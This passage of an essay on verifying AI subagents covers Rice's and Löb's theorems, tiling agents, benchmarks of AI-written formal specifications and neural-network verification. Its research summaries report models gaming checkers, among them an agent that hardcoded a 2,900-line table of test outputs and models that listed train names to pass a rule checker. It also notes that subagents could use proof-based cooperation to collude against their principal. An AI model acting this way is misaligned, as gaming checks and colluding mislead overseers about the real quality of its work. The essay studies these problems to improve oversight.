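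Good behaviour is also undecidable for programs that are guaranteed to halt. B always responds, because it runs M for only n steps at a time, and a programmer could write it in a language that allows only loops of fixed length. So even for programs in that language, no algorithm can decide which ones will stay within their limits on every sequence of quotes.

The question becomes decidable if the principal limits both running time and input size, since the principal can then test every input. But a 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and checking a billion a second would take 585 years. A quote with a price, a part number, a supplier and a date can easily exceed 64 bits. Time limits can also stop a good subagent in the middle of a negotiation, before it has bought the part.

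A real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) treat about 2⁸⁰ steps as manageable and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ as hopeless. A machine that examined 10¹⁸ states a second would get through 2⁸⁰ in two weeks. But a memory of only 125 kilobytes, or a million bits, can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. To check a subagent exhaustively, the principal must therefore build it with very little memory or group its states into a much smaller model.

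Exhaustively checking one machine also proves nothing about a larger one. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can even list all the statements of first-order logic (a standard language for mathematical statements) that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita uses this to argue that undecidability remains a problem even when hardware is finite. But many individual statements that cover every size can be proved, for example, that the spending limit holds for any number of orders.

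### Subagents that write new code

A proof made when a subagent is built has to cover all the code the subagent will later run. If the subagent can write any program and give it full authority, the subagent needs a way to tell good programs from bad ones, and Rice's theorem applies to the subagent just as it did to the principal.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a version of this for a gate that accepts or rejects changes to an AI. If proposed changes can refer to the gate, no computable gate that always answers can accept every good change and reject every bad one. For example, a proposed buying program could run the gate on its own code, then overspend if the gate accepts it and behave well if not. A gate that never accepts bad programs has to reject this one, and so rejects a program that behaves well. The result holds even if the gate has a perfect definition of what the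 principal wants.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses Rice's theorem to argue that no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. It concludes that such limits constrain self-improvement without ruling it out. That seems right, since a principal can reject every bad change if it accepts losing some good ones.

One way to do this is to keep a verified part that new code cannot alter, such as a fixed check of each order against the remaining budget. The buying program could then rewrite its method of choosing suppliers every day without breaking its spending limit. As with the gate described earlier, this works only if the program has no other way to pay suppliers, and it does not ensure that the program searches properly for them.

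Another way is to let the subagent run new code only with a proof that the code meets the original specification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* places the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, in this category. The machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the change is worthwhile. Requiring a proof delays changes and loses some improvements. If each check took 81 minutes, as the one for the xv6 kernel did, a subagent could change at most 17 times a day. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that doesn't wait for the check will act for a while without a valid certificate.

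### How far the recent arguments reach

No algorithm can certify all fully general AIs without mistakes or omissions. Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that no engineering can produce an AI that is both fully general and lastingly certifiable as safe. But the paper accepts that a single fixed system can be verifiable, and a builder needs to verify only the system it builds.

The argument about systems that change contains a more specific error. Gumbau Mezquita correctly proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change will alter its status as safe or unsafe, but then infers that this is undecidable even for programs already known to be safe. The inference fails for the paper's own example, where "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification leaves it answering only the input 0. Every safe program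 becomes unsafe, so for these programs an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The original question was undecidable only because the algorithm was not given whether the program was safe to begin with.

The paper also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The buying program with a fixed budget check is a counterexample, because its choices can keep changing forever while its spending limit still holds. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges such restrictions and counts them as a loss of generality, but a buying program loses little by being unable to overspend.

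Another of the paper's theorems shows that any verifier that observes a program on finitely many inputs can miss a violation on some other input. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to verifiers that read the code, since a proof about a few lines can cover every input. A supervisor that checks proofs also does not have to be as capable as the AI it supervises, although the paper assumes it does. For example, Metamath's 300-line checker can check a proof about a program far more complex than itself.

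*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. This does not follow, because a computer that can run any program can also run one that adds up prices, and its behaviour is then easy to predict.

In a paper that first appeared in 2024, Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AIs and propose building AIs from verified parts instead. A finite set of parts, combined through operations that preserve the desired property, can produce infinitely many systems that have it. This answers the claim that undecidability makes verified AI impossible. The principal still has to find parts that are useful enough and a property that combining them preserves.

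Melo and colleagues' main example is a filter in which a judge function examines each output of a model and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always halt, every output that leaves the system satisfies the judge. But a judge that allows orders of up to 10,000 would pass two orders of 6,000 each, which together exceed a 10,000 budget. Melo and colleagues recognise that a guarantee about one output may not extend to an agent that runs in a loop, and they propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

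They then claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. That holds for inputs of a fixed length, which they assume in their neural-network example, but not for inputs of unlimited length, as B shows. They also suggest giving the AI a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any reward. This penalty is only an incentive to stop, like a bonus in an employment contract, so it doesn't guarantee halting as a counter does. The principal would still need to prove that the subagent responds to the penalty.

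Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

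In the simplest version of the proof, a verifier A always answers whether a program halts on every input. Consider a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G always halts, G runs forever; otherwise, G halts at once. An accurate A cannot answer that G always halts, because that answer would be false. So G halts, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove it, but A cannot give the right answer.

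The problem remains even with a time limit. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that has a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but an accurate and trusted system A needs almost T steps to establish this. They prove a similar result for verifiers that check for harmful behaviour. Allowing some error doesn't help much either. A verifier that always halts and gives probabilities within 0.25 of the true values must still give no answer for some program that can be proved to halt with probability at least 0.99.

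The theorem is correct, but its definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding, since a single missed problem disqualifies a system. The human's advantage comes from the extra assumption that A is accurate, not from better reasoning. If a program could simulate a trusted human expert, the same construction would defeat the expert. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing for human superiority and that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their first version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used "safe" where the published paper has "accurate", which made the result sound broader than it is.

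This limitation matters little for an AI that uses a trusted verifier. The verifier will not return a verdict on programs like G, but such programs are of little use for buying parts. If the AI needed G, it could prove for itself that G halts.

### Löb's theorem

Trusting the verifier is a separate problem when subagents act on proofs that the principal never sees. A principal might give a subagent the rule "take an action only if you can prove it safe". To approve this subagent in advance, the principal would like to prove that whatever the subagent proves is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules this out if both use the same proof system.

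Let S be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement that S has a proof of φ. Löb's theorem is:

if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if φ is provable in S, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. If S could prove this for every φ, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and so it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and so it cannot prove this about a subagent that uses the same system.

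The proof uses three facts about S. If S proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. S can prove that combining a proof of φ → χ with a proof of φ gives a proof of χ. And S proves □φ → □□φ, so it can prove that its own proofs are checkable. A standard technique for constructing self-referential statements gives a statement ψ for which S proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

1. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → φ. But □ψ then has a proof too, so φ has one. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
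2. By assumption S proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
3. The statement □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ and therefore □ψ.
4. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, S proves φ.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this theorem to AIs that build other AIs. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which can then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action b only if S proves that b achieves its goal G. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but chooses actions the first agent cannot foresee. The first agent knows that the successor will have a proof of "b achieves G" for each action it takes. To conclude that those actions really will achieve G, it needs

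□(b achieves G) → (b achieves G)

for every b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it could already prove would achieve G. An agent that could do that for every possible action would have little need for a successor that reasons for itself.

### Ways round the obstacle

The principal can use a stronger system than its subagent. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and form each system Sₙ₊₁ by adding to Sₙ the assumption that whatever Sₙ proves is true. A principal that reasons in S₃ can trust a subagent that reasons in S₂, which can trust one in S₁, which can trust one in S₀. This is enough for an AI with a few layers of delegation, since ordinary arithmetic is strong enough for proofs about budgets. But a subagent that replaced itself every day for ten years would have to start about 3,650 levels above S₀, and it would still run out of levels eventually.

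Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that most standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and constructs two logics that avoid this. Löb's theorem follows from the three facts used in its proof together with self-referential statements, so any logic that escapes the theorem must give up at least one of these. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests replacing proofs with estimates that further arguments can overturn. According to the paper, a system of this kind could plausibly trust itself, but the principal would then have an estimate instead of a guarantee.

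In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) made progress by replacing proof with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem does not hold. They define trusting another agent as having no preference for modifying it. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. Another is that its separate choices fit together well. They call their first version of this second assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then replace it with more detailed ones. They present their theorems as sketches.

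*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of unsigned notes, extends this work to agents that do not know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. In the notes' model, errors at different steps add rather than multiply, and they shrink towards zero on average as the agent learns. But trust here means only that the principal expects no gain from changing the subagent. A subagent that will occasionally cause a disaster can meet that standard if every available change looks worse.

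Löb's theorem still matters in practice, even though real subagents find only short proofs. For any fixed length k, a consistent S can check every proof of up to k symbols and so prove that none establishes 0 = 1, but that search soon becomes too long. A general argument for every large k brings the obstacle back. In 2019 the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Suppose S can prove, for all large k, that a statement φ[k] is true if it has a proof of up to k symbols. Then φ[k] does have such a proof once k is large enough. So if S could prove, for all large k, that 0 = 1 has no proof of up to k symbols, S would be inconsistent.

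For this theorem, Critch assumed that S can verify a proof with another proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) puts the theorem on a firmer basis by proving a weaker, polynomial bound on that growth and showing that this bound is enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open question how long the shortest proof of φ might have to be, given a proof of □φ → φ of a certain length. A good answer would help a principal work out how much computation such reasoning needs.

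The bounded theorem can also help subagents work together. DupocBot is a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. When two copies meet, a proof within that limit that they cooperate would make them cooperate. The bounded theorem shows that such a proof exists if the limit is large enough, so both cooperate. Subagents that can read each other's code might use this to coordinate without going through the principal, or to collude against the principal.

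### Checking proofs one at a time

The principal can avoid Löb's obstacle by having the subagent hand over each proof, as in proof-carrying code and in systems that require a proof for every action. If the principal's checker accepts the subagent's proof that an order is safe, the principal has a proof in its own system and the same reason to believe the order is safe as if it had found the proof itself. It doesn't need the general claim that everything the subagent proves is true.

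Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, distinguishes proving each instance of a statement from proving the general statement. A finite mechanical check settles whether any given candidate is a proof of 0 = 1 in a formal system S. If S is consistent, S can therefore prove, for each candidate separately, that the candidate is not such a proof, but S cannot prove the general statement that no candidate is.

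The principal cannot do all this checking in advance, and distance can make it slow, since a subagent on Mars would have to wait at least six minutes for a reply. The AI could instead send a gate with the subagent, after proving that the gate allows only actions with a valid proof of safety in S. By Löb's theorem, it could not prove in S that all those actions will be safe. But the AI already acts on proofs in S at home without having proved S sound, so using the same gate on Mars requires no additional trust in S.

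This reasoning is surprisingly hard to turn into a formal rule. Weaver considers a rule under which a proof that A is provable licenses the same actions as a proof of A. The rule does not cover an agent that has proved only that "A is true or A is provable", though intuitively this should be enough, since A would be true either way. Such cases do not arise for a gate that accepts only direct proofs that an action is safe.

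## Whether open-ended tasks can be specified

A proof checker can confirm that a subagent follows a formal rule, but someone has to write the rule. For some tasks the rule takes only two lines, and for others nobody knows how to begin writing it. Most of the work an AI would want to delegate probably falls between these extremes.

### From sorting to research

Sorting a list of numbers is near the easy end. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use it to show how a specification can fall short. Suppose it says only that the output must be in order:

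output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j.

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. A checker would rightly accept a proof of that. Requiring the output to be as long as the input does not help much, since the program could return a row of zeros. The missing clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

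for every number x, x appears as often in the output as in the input.

Together, the two clauses allow exactly one output for each input, because a collection of numbers can be put in order in only one way.

These clauses don't cover speed. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order satisfies both clauses, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. The principal needs a third clause limiting running time, which is also easy to write.

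A purchasing task is harder to specify because, as with the two hotel plans, different orders can satisfy the same specification even though the principal clearly prefers one of them.

Suppose that an AI wants a subagent to find a promising research direction in battery chemistry. Its specification could require a question, a method and a budget below 10,000, but a meaningless question could meet those requirements. It could also require that no paper in a certain database asks a similar question. That would need a formal measure of similarity, and it would still allow questions that nobody has asked because they are pointless, such as whether the day of the week affects how fast batteries charge.

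So the AI has to say what "promising" means. It might require a reasonable chance that direction d leads to something valuable within two years:

P(value of results > v, if someone pursues d) ≥ 0.2.

Two of the formula's terms, P and value, are undefined, so it is less precise than it looks. Estimating P requires a model that predicts what experiments will find, and anyone with a good model would have little need for the experiments. Value needs a measure, such as citations, which are easy to count, but a subagent that aims for citations will choose a fashionable topic.

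A merged AI could specify the task as choosing the direction with the highest expected utility under its own utility function. But it would have no usable way to prove that anything meets that specification. Predicting every consequence was already too much for a small program choosing between two bolts, and here the consequences depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

Tomašev and colleagues treat subjectivity as a separate obstacle. Their example is designing a compelling logo, where success depends on someone's preferences, so that person must give feedback throughout the work. Inside a single AI, those preferences belong to the principal, whose feedback is a form of monitoring.

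### Weak, wrong and missing specifications

Let R be the set of input-output pairs that the principal would accept, and S the set that the specification accepts. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if S ⊆ R, so it accepts nothing unwanted, and complete if R ⊆ S, so it rejects nothing acceptable.

A specification is too weak if it accepts everything in R and other things too. An example is a sorting specification without the rearrangement clause. A successful proof does not reveal this weakness, since a weaker statement is usually easier to prove.

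A wrong specification describes a different task from the one intended. In one of Amster and colleagues' examples, a program should remove the first item of a list, but the specification mistakenly requires it to keep the first item and remove the last. The verifier accepts a program that does this.

Some wrong specifications are easier to notice than others. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that finds a number's position in an ordered list and should return −1 if the number is absent. If the specification forbids −1, no program can satisfy it for every list, and the proof fails. If the specification instead assumes that the list has no repeated numbers, the proof succeeds but guarantees nothing about lists with repeats.

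The research task fails differently, because nobody has a formal statement S that comes close to R. Fixing a clause of S does not help when the principal can recognise a good answer but cannot say in advance what makes it good.

A machine also cannot settle whether S equals R by comparing two formulas. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that only the user knows the intended meaning. An AI principal has an advantage over a human user because it could judge thousands of sample outputs and compare its verdicts with the specification's, though making those judgements would still use resources.

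### How well AI systems write specifications

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had models write specifications for 189 small Lean tasks that later studies used to measure proving. It judged each specification against a human-checked one and a set of test cases, typically five that it should accept and twelve that it should reject. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 51.0% of the specifications right at the first attempt but only 3.6% of the proofs. About a year later, Yao's set-up started from the human-checked specifications and produced proved programs for 96.3% of the tasks. Writing a specification may well now be harder than proving that a program meets it.

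*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,389 more complex problems and uses proof to detect weak specifications. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. The verifier takes an arbitrary value that meets the specification and tries to prove that it equals the program's output. The proof fails because a + 100 would also meet the specification.

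Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of these problems in four attempts each, though it had solved 75.81% of an older, simpler set. A solution needed correct code, a tight specification and a proof in each direction, so the result doesn't show which part the model failed at. The method also suits delegation poorly, because it accepts a specification only if it fully determines the program's output, and a principal delegates partly to leave choices open.

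Low scores can also result from the grading method. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested specifications for 164 short problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted all the correct outputs, about 756 per problem on average, and could not prove that it accepted any wrong output. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 28.05%. But it could prove that only 30.49% of the expert-written specifications accepted all the correct outputs, so its score was probably close to the highest the test allowed.

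Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by turning specifications into programs and running them on test cases. Their 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where contestants try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, and the tests include those inputs. With $2.50 and 75 minutes per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and the best of three open models for 25.5%. Newer models would probably do better.

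Many of the failures were specifications that accepted invalid inputs or incorrect outputs. If Agarwal and colleagues had counted only the tests with valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%. They also found that, of 187 tasks for which the model had written a faulty specification, it could solve 153 in ordinary code. A model can evidently do a task without being able to specify it correctly.

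A principal often already has a program and wants to know whether it is correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a C program that might be faulty. For the 903 faulty programs, each of three models wrote a faithful specification only about a quarter of the time. That figure may understate GPT-5.5's rate, because 303 of its specifications were too complicated for the researchers' method to classify and the models ran with reasoning switched off.

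Only 33 of the faulty programs passed verification against a specification from GPT-5.5, but in 27 of those cases the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. For correct programs, specifications passed verification more often when models were given only the code (22.7%) than when they were also given the requirement (18.5%). This suggests the problem could get worse if an AI rewards the writer of its specifications whenever verification succeeds, because the reward would encourage the writer to describe the program instead of the task.

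All these tasks have right answers that fit on a page or so. Specifying a larger system also requires deciding how much detail to include. *Specula* (2026), which uses agents to write specifications of real system code, reports that agents have no reliable way to make this choice. For well-known protocols, they often use textbook rules even where the software deliberately departs from them.

### Training against an incomplete check

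A weak specification does little harm if the subagent does the job properly anyway. Training makes proper work less likely, because it rewards whatever the check accepts.

Tan (2026) observed this with a real verifier in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a small language model to write programs in Dafny. The model received full reward when the verifier accepted a program and a tenth of that when the program only compiled. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

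Tan then inspected the outputs for five of these problems. One specification, for a problem about packing cowbells, required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the program called it. The training system rejected programs that altered the specification, so the weaknesses were already in the specifications. Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from exploiting such weaknesses. Tan later removed about half of a larger collection of tasks, mainly because their specifications were weak, trivial or gave away the answer, and the reward in a new run peaked at 0.247.

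*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studied a simpler check that involved no proofs about programs. Models had to find a logical rule that explained why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train in the example, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains and testing the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names does not. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that failed only after the renaming, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano gave 368. Eight models that had apparently not trained on automatically checked rewards gave no such answers, though OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to confirm which of its models are in that group.

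A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the ordinary checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. After about 250 steps, the first copy began to earn reward from answers that failed under renaming, but the second did not. In this case, a better check prevented the problem, which supports the view that careful specification is worth the effort.

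*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coding agents exploit tests, again without formal proofs. The agents built 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. They could see tests of individual features but not a second set that tested those features in combination. In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

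A proof covering every C program would have ruled out this table, because a finite table cannot hold infinitely many answers. But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the features worked individually but failed in combination, which a proof about each feature alone would not detect. The difference between visible and hidden scores varied widely between runs, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the system's size.

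Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from training. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some hold that training works despite a checker's errors and that any cheating was already present in the model, while others hold that training amplifies it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training does not help to detect wrong answers that the checker accepted. The paper proposes auditing some of the answers and correcting the training accordingly, so a principal that trains its subagents this way still has to do some monitoring.

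### Dividing the task

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI keep dividing a task until it can check every part. This works for sorting. One subagent sorts the first half of a list, another sorts the second half, and a third merges the two sorted halves without losing or adding anything. If each step has a proof of correctness, the principal can prove that the final list is sorted.

That last proof is easy to overlook. If the parts have specifications φ₁ to φₖ and the whole task has specification Φ, the principal needs to prove that

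(φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₖ) → Φ.

A checker can verify the division only if Φ exists. The research task has no Φ, so the principal has to judge by other means whether good parts would combine into a good whole.

SpecBench shows that features that work individually can fail when combined. In one database, the commands for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups each worked alone, and the program passed every visible test. But it passed only 35% of the hidden tests, because the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had created. Adding tests of combined features narrowed the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

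The research task can be partly divided. One subagent can provably search every paper in a database for certain terms. Another can list the questions those papers leave open, and a third can add up the cost of the equipment needed to study each one. Someone then has to choose the question that matters most, and this step is as hard to specify as the original task. Dividing the work isolates this choice, so the AI could make it itself and delegate the rest. But it would know the questions only from summaries, and a good choice may depend on details that only the subagents have read.

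If a subagent proposes how to divide the task, the principal has delegated one of the hardest parts of the job. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains of delegation, in which each agent carries out any instruction that breaks no firm rule and passes small misunderstandings on to the next. If each of ten successive instructions has an independent 95% chance of preserving what the principal meant, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%. Proofs at the end of the chain would confirm that the last subagent followed its instruction, even if that instruction no longer matched what the principal meant.

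### Bans, libraries and a second AI

A principal may be able to specify what an agent must never do even when it cannot specify what it wants. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that securing only the properties people can define formally would greatly reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit a system. For example, an AI could prove that its research subagent never exceeds its budget and never runs code outside a closed environment, whatever research direction the subagent recommends.

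Bans can also be too weak. A rule against deleting files does not stop a program from overwriting them with blanks. Even a perfect list of bans, like the gate described earlier, does little to improve the quality of the work.

Another reply is to build a library of specifications that experts have already reviewed. In the earlier purchasing example, writing and reviewing a specification cost 100. If fifty subagents can use the same specification, the cost falls to 2 each. Sorting, payments and file access come up often enough for this to work well.

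Expert review is less reliable than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues report that an earlier analysis found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in one well-known collection, and that their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. A specification can also be right for one use and misleading for the next. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a theorem about a software library that covers only one particular sequence of calls, though a reader who sees the label "verified" may assume it covers them all. The paper predicts that this kind of gap will become the main risk as proofs become easier to produce. For a task that nobody has attempted before, there will often be no reviewed specification to reuse.

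The AI could also have a second AI write or review its specifications. Simply asking a model whether a specification matches the requirement is not very reliable. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

Amster and colleagues split the review between two models. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares this translation with the requirement without seeing the specification. The separation matters because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to assume the specification describes sorting. On their Dafny examples, the method caught 94.5% of faulty specifications and accepted 91.7% of faithful ones. On Lean, it caught 88.4% of faulty specifications. A single model with the same guidance caught more, but it also wrongly rejected far more faithful ones.

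For a rough estimate of the combined effect, suppose a model writes 1,000 specifications and 222 are faulty, matching the best model's failure rate in *Verus-SpecGym*. If the Dafny rates applied, the review would let through about 12 faulty specifications and reject about 65 good ones, so fewer than 2% of the accepted specifications would be faulty. The true figure could be higher, because these rates come from different tasks and the hardest mistakes to avoid may also be the hardest to spot.

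The principal has no proof about this reviewer and has to test it, as with the expert that rated hotels. The method also needs a plain-language requirement that describes what the principal wants. For the research task, a translation might read "returns a question that resembles fewer than five existing papers". The principal would see at once that this isn't what it meant by promising, but would still have to come up with something better.

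### From watching the work to stating the task

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes agents that built verified checking tools without human code review, concludes that human attention now belongs on the specifications. How much this costs an AI depends on how often it can use each one. Let s be the cost of writing and reviewing a specification, n the number of uses before the task changes, a the cost of a full audit, and u the share of that audit which is still necessary because the specification leaves something out. If finding proofs costs almost nothing, the agency cost per use, leaving aside any loss that audits miss, is

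s/n + ua.

With invented but plausible figures, the three tasks come out very differently.

| Task | s | n | a | u | Cost per use with a specification | Cost per use with audits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Buying parts | 100 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Choosing a research direction | 100 | 1 | 50 | 0.9 | 145 | 50 |

For sorting, verification removes the cost of watching and adds almost no other cost. For buying parts, it removes two thirds of the cost. Stating the task accounts for only 0.1 of what remains, and the other 0.9 is the cost of watching what the specification leaves out. For the research direction, the AI spends 100 on a specification that saves 5 in audits, so it would do better to audit the work or choose the direction itself. A specification that covered only a tenth of the audit would save more than it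 cost if the AI could use it for more than 20 such choices, for instance to screen out proposals that exceed the budget or repeat published work.

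## Whether learned components can be verified

An AI will have reason to use trained neural networks for work that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as judging a supplier's reliability or spotting a cracked bearing in a photograph. Proof at construction can remove the agency costs of such work only if proofs can cover these learned components, or if ordinary code can replace them without much loss. Researchers can now often do one or the other for small networks and narrow tasks, but they can do neither for the large language models that developers use as subagents today.

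### How training differs from programming

The proof that the buying program never overspends depended on one check that a programmer had put before every order for that purpose, so the proof could ignore how the program chose its suppliers. A neural network has no such check. It multiplies its inputs by a large set of numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions, layer after layer. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time until the outputs score well, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. If the trained network stays within a budget, that behavior probably depends on many weights that also affect its other behavior, so a prover cannot examine one part and ignore the rest.

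Proofs about learned components are also harder to update after a change. When the xv6 researchers edited their kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, presumably because most of the code was the same as before. But another day of training can change nearly every weight in a network, and little of the old proof may carry over.

Often there is also no formal property to prove. A network that inspects photographs of bearings should report a crack when there is one, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a crack. Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. For a photograph x and a small number ε, it requires that:

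for every photograph x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

This can be true even when the label is wrong. It also covers only photographs almost identical to x, and photographs of tomorrow's bearings will be different.

Some networks have properties worth proving for a wide range of inputs. For example, a network that predicts prices should never predict a lower total for a larger order, and one that steers an aircraft should never turn it towards another aircraft.

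### A network with two units

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A tiny network with two of them shows how verification works:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the claim is that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. This is true because f(x) is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1.

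The simplest method bounds each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum is at most 2, which does not prove the claim. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the method ignores that both units depend on the same x. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

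Splitting the problem into two cases fixes the mistake. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and the first gives x, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −x, so the sum is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so they prove the claim.

With n such units, there may be 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking every combination would mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

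Fortunately, a verifier can often avoid splitting. ReLU(x + 3) needs no split, because x + 3 is positive for every x between −1 and 1. Another trick is to replace each unit with a straight line that lies on or above it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, which proves the claim without splitting. The best current tools start with lines like these and split only when the resulting bound is too loose.

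Katz and colleagues used a different method that also delayed splitting as long as possible. They proved, for example, that the aircraft networks always indicate no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some true claims about networks have no short proof, so even a very capable subagent could not supply one. This weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's point that proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find. For one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind most language models, Großmann reports a harder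 worst case, in which the memory needed for verification can grow exponentially. Like Rice's theorem, these results concern the hardest cases, and a network trained to be easy to verify may not be one of them.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools, which had to prove each property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The table lists some of the networks.

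| Network | Weights | Property | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same label | 20 seconds |
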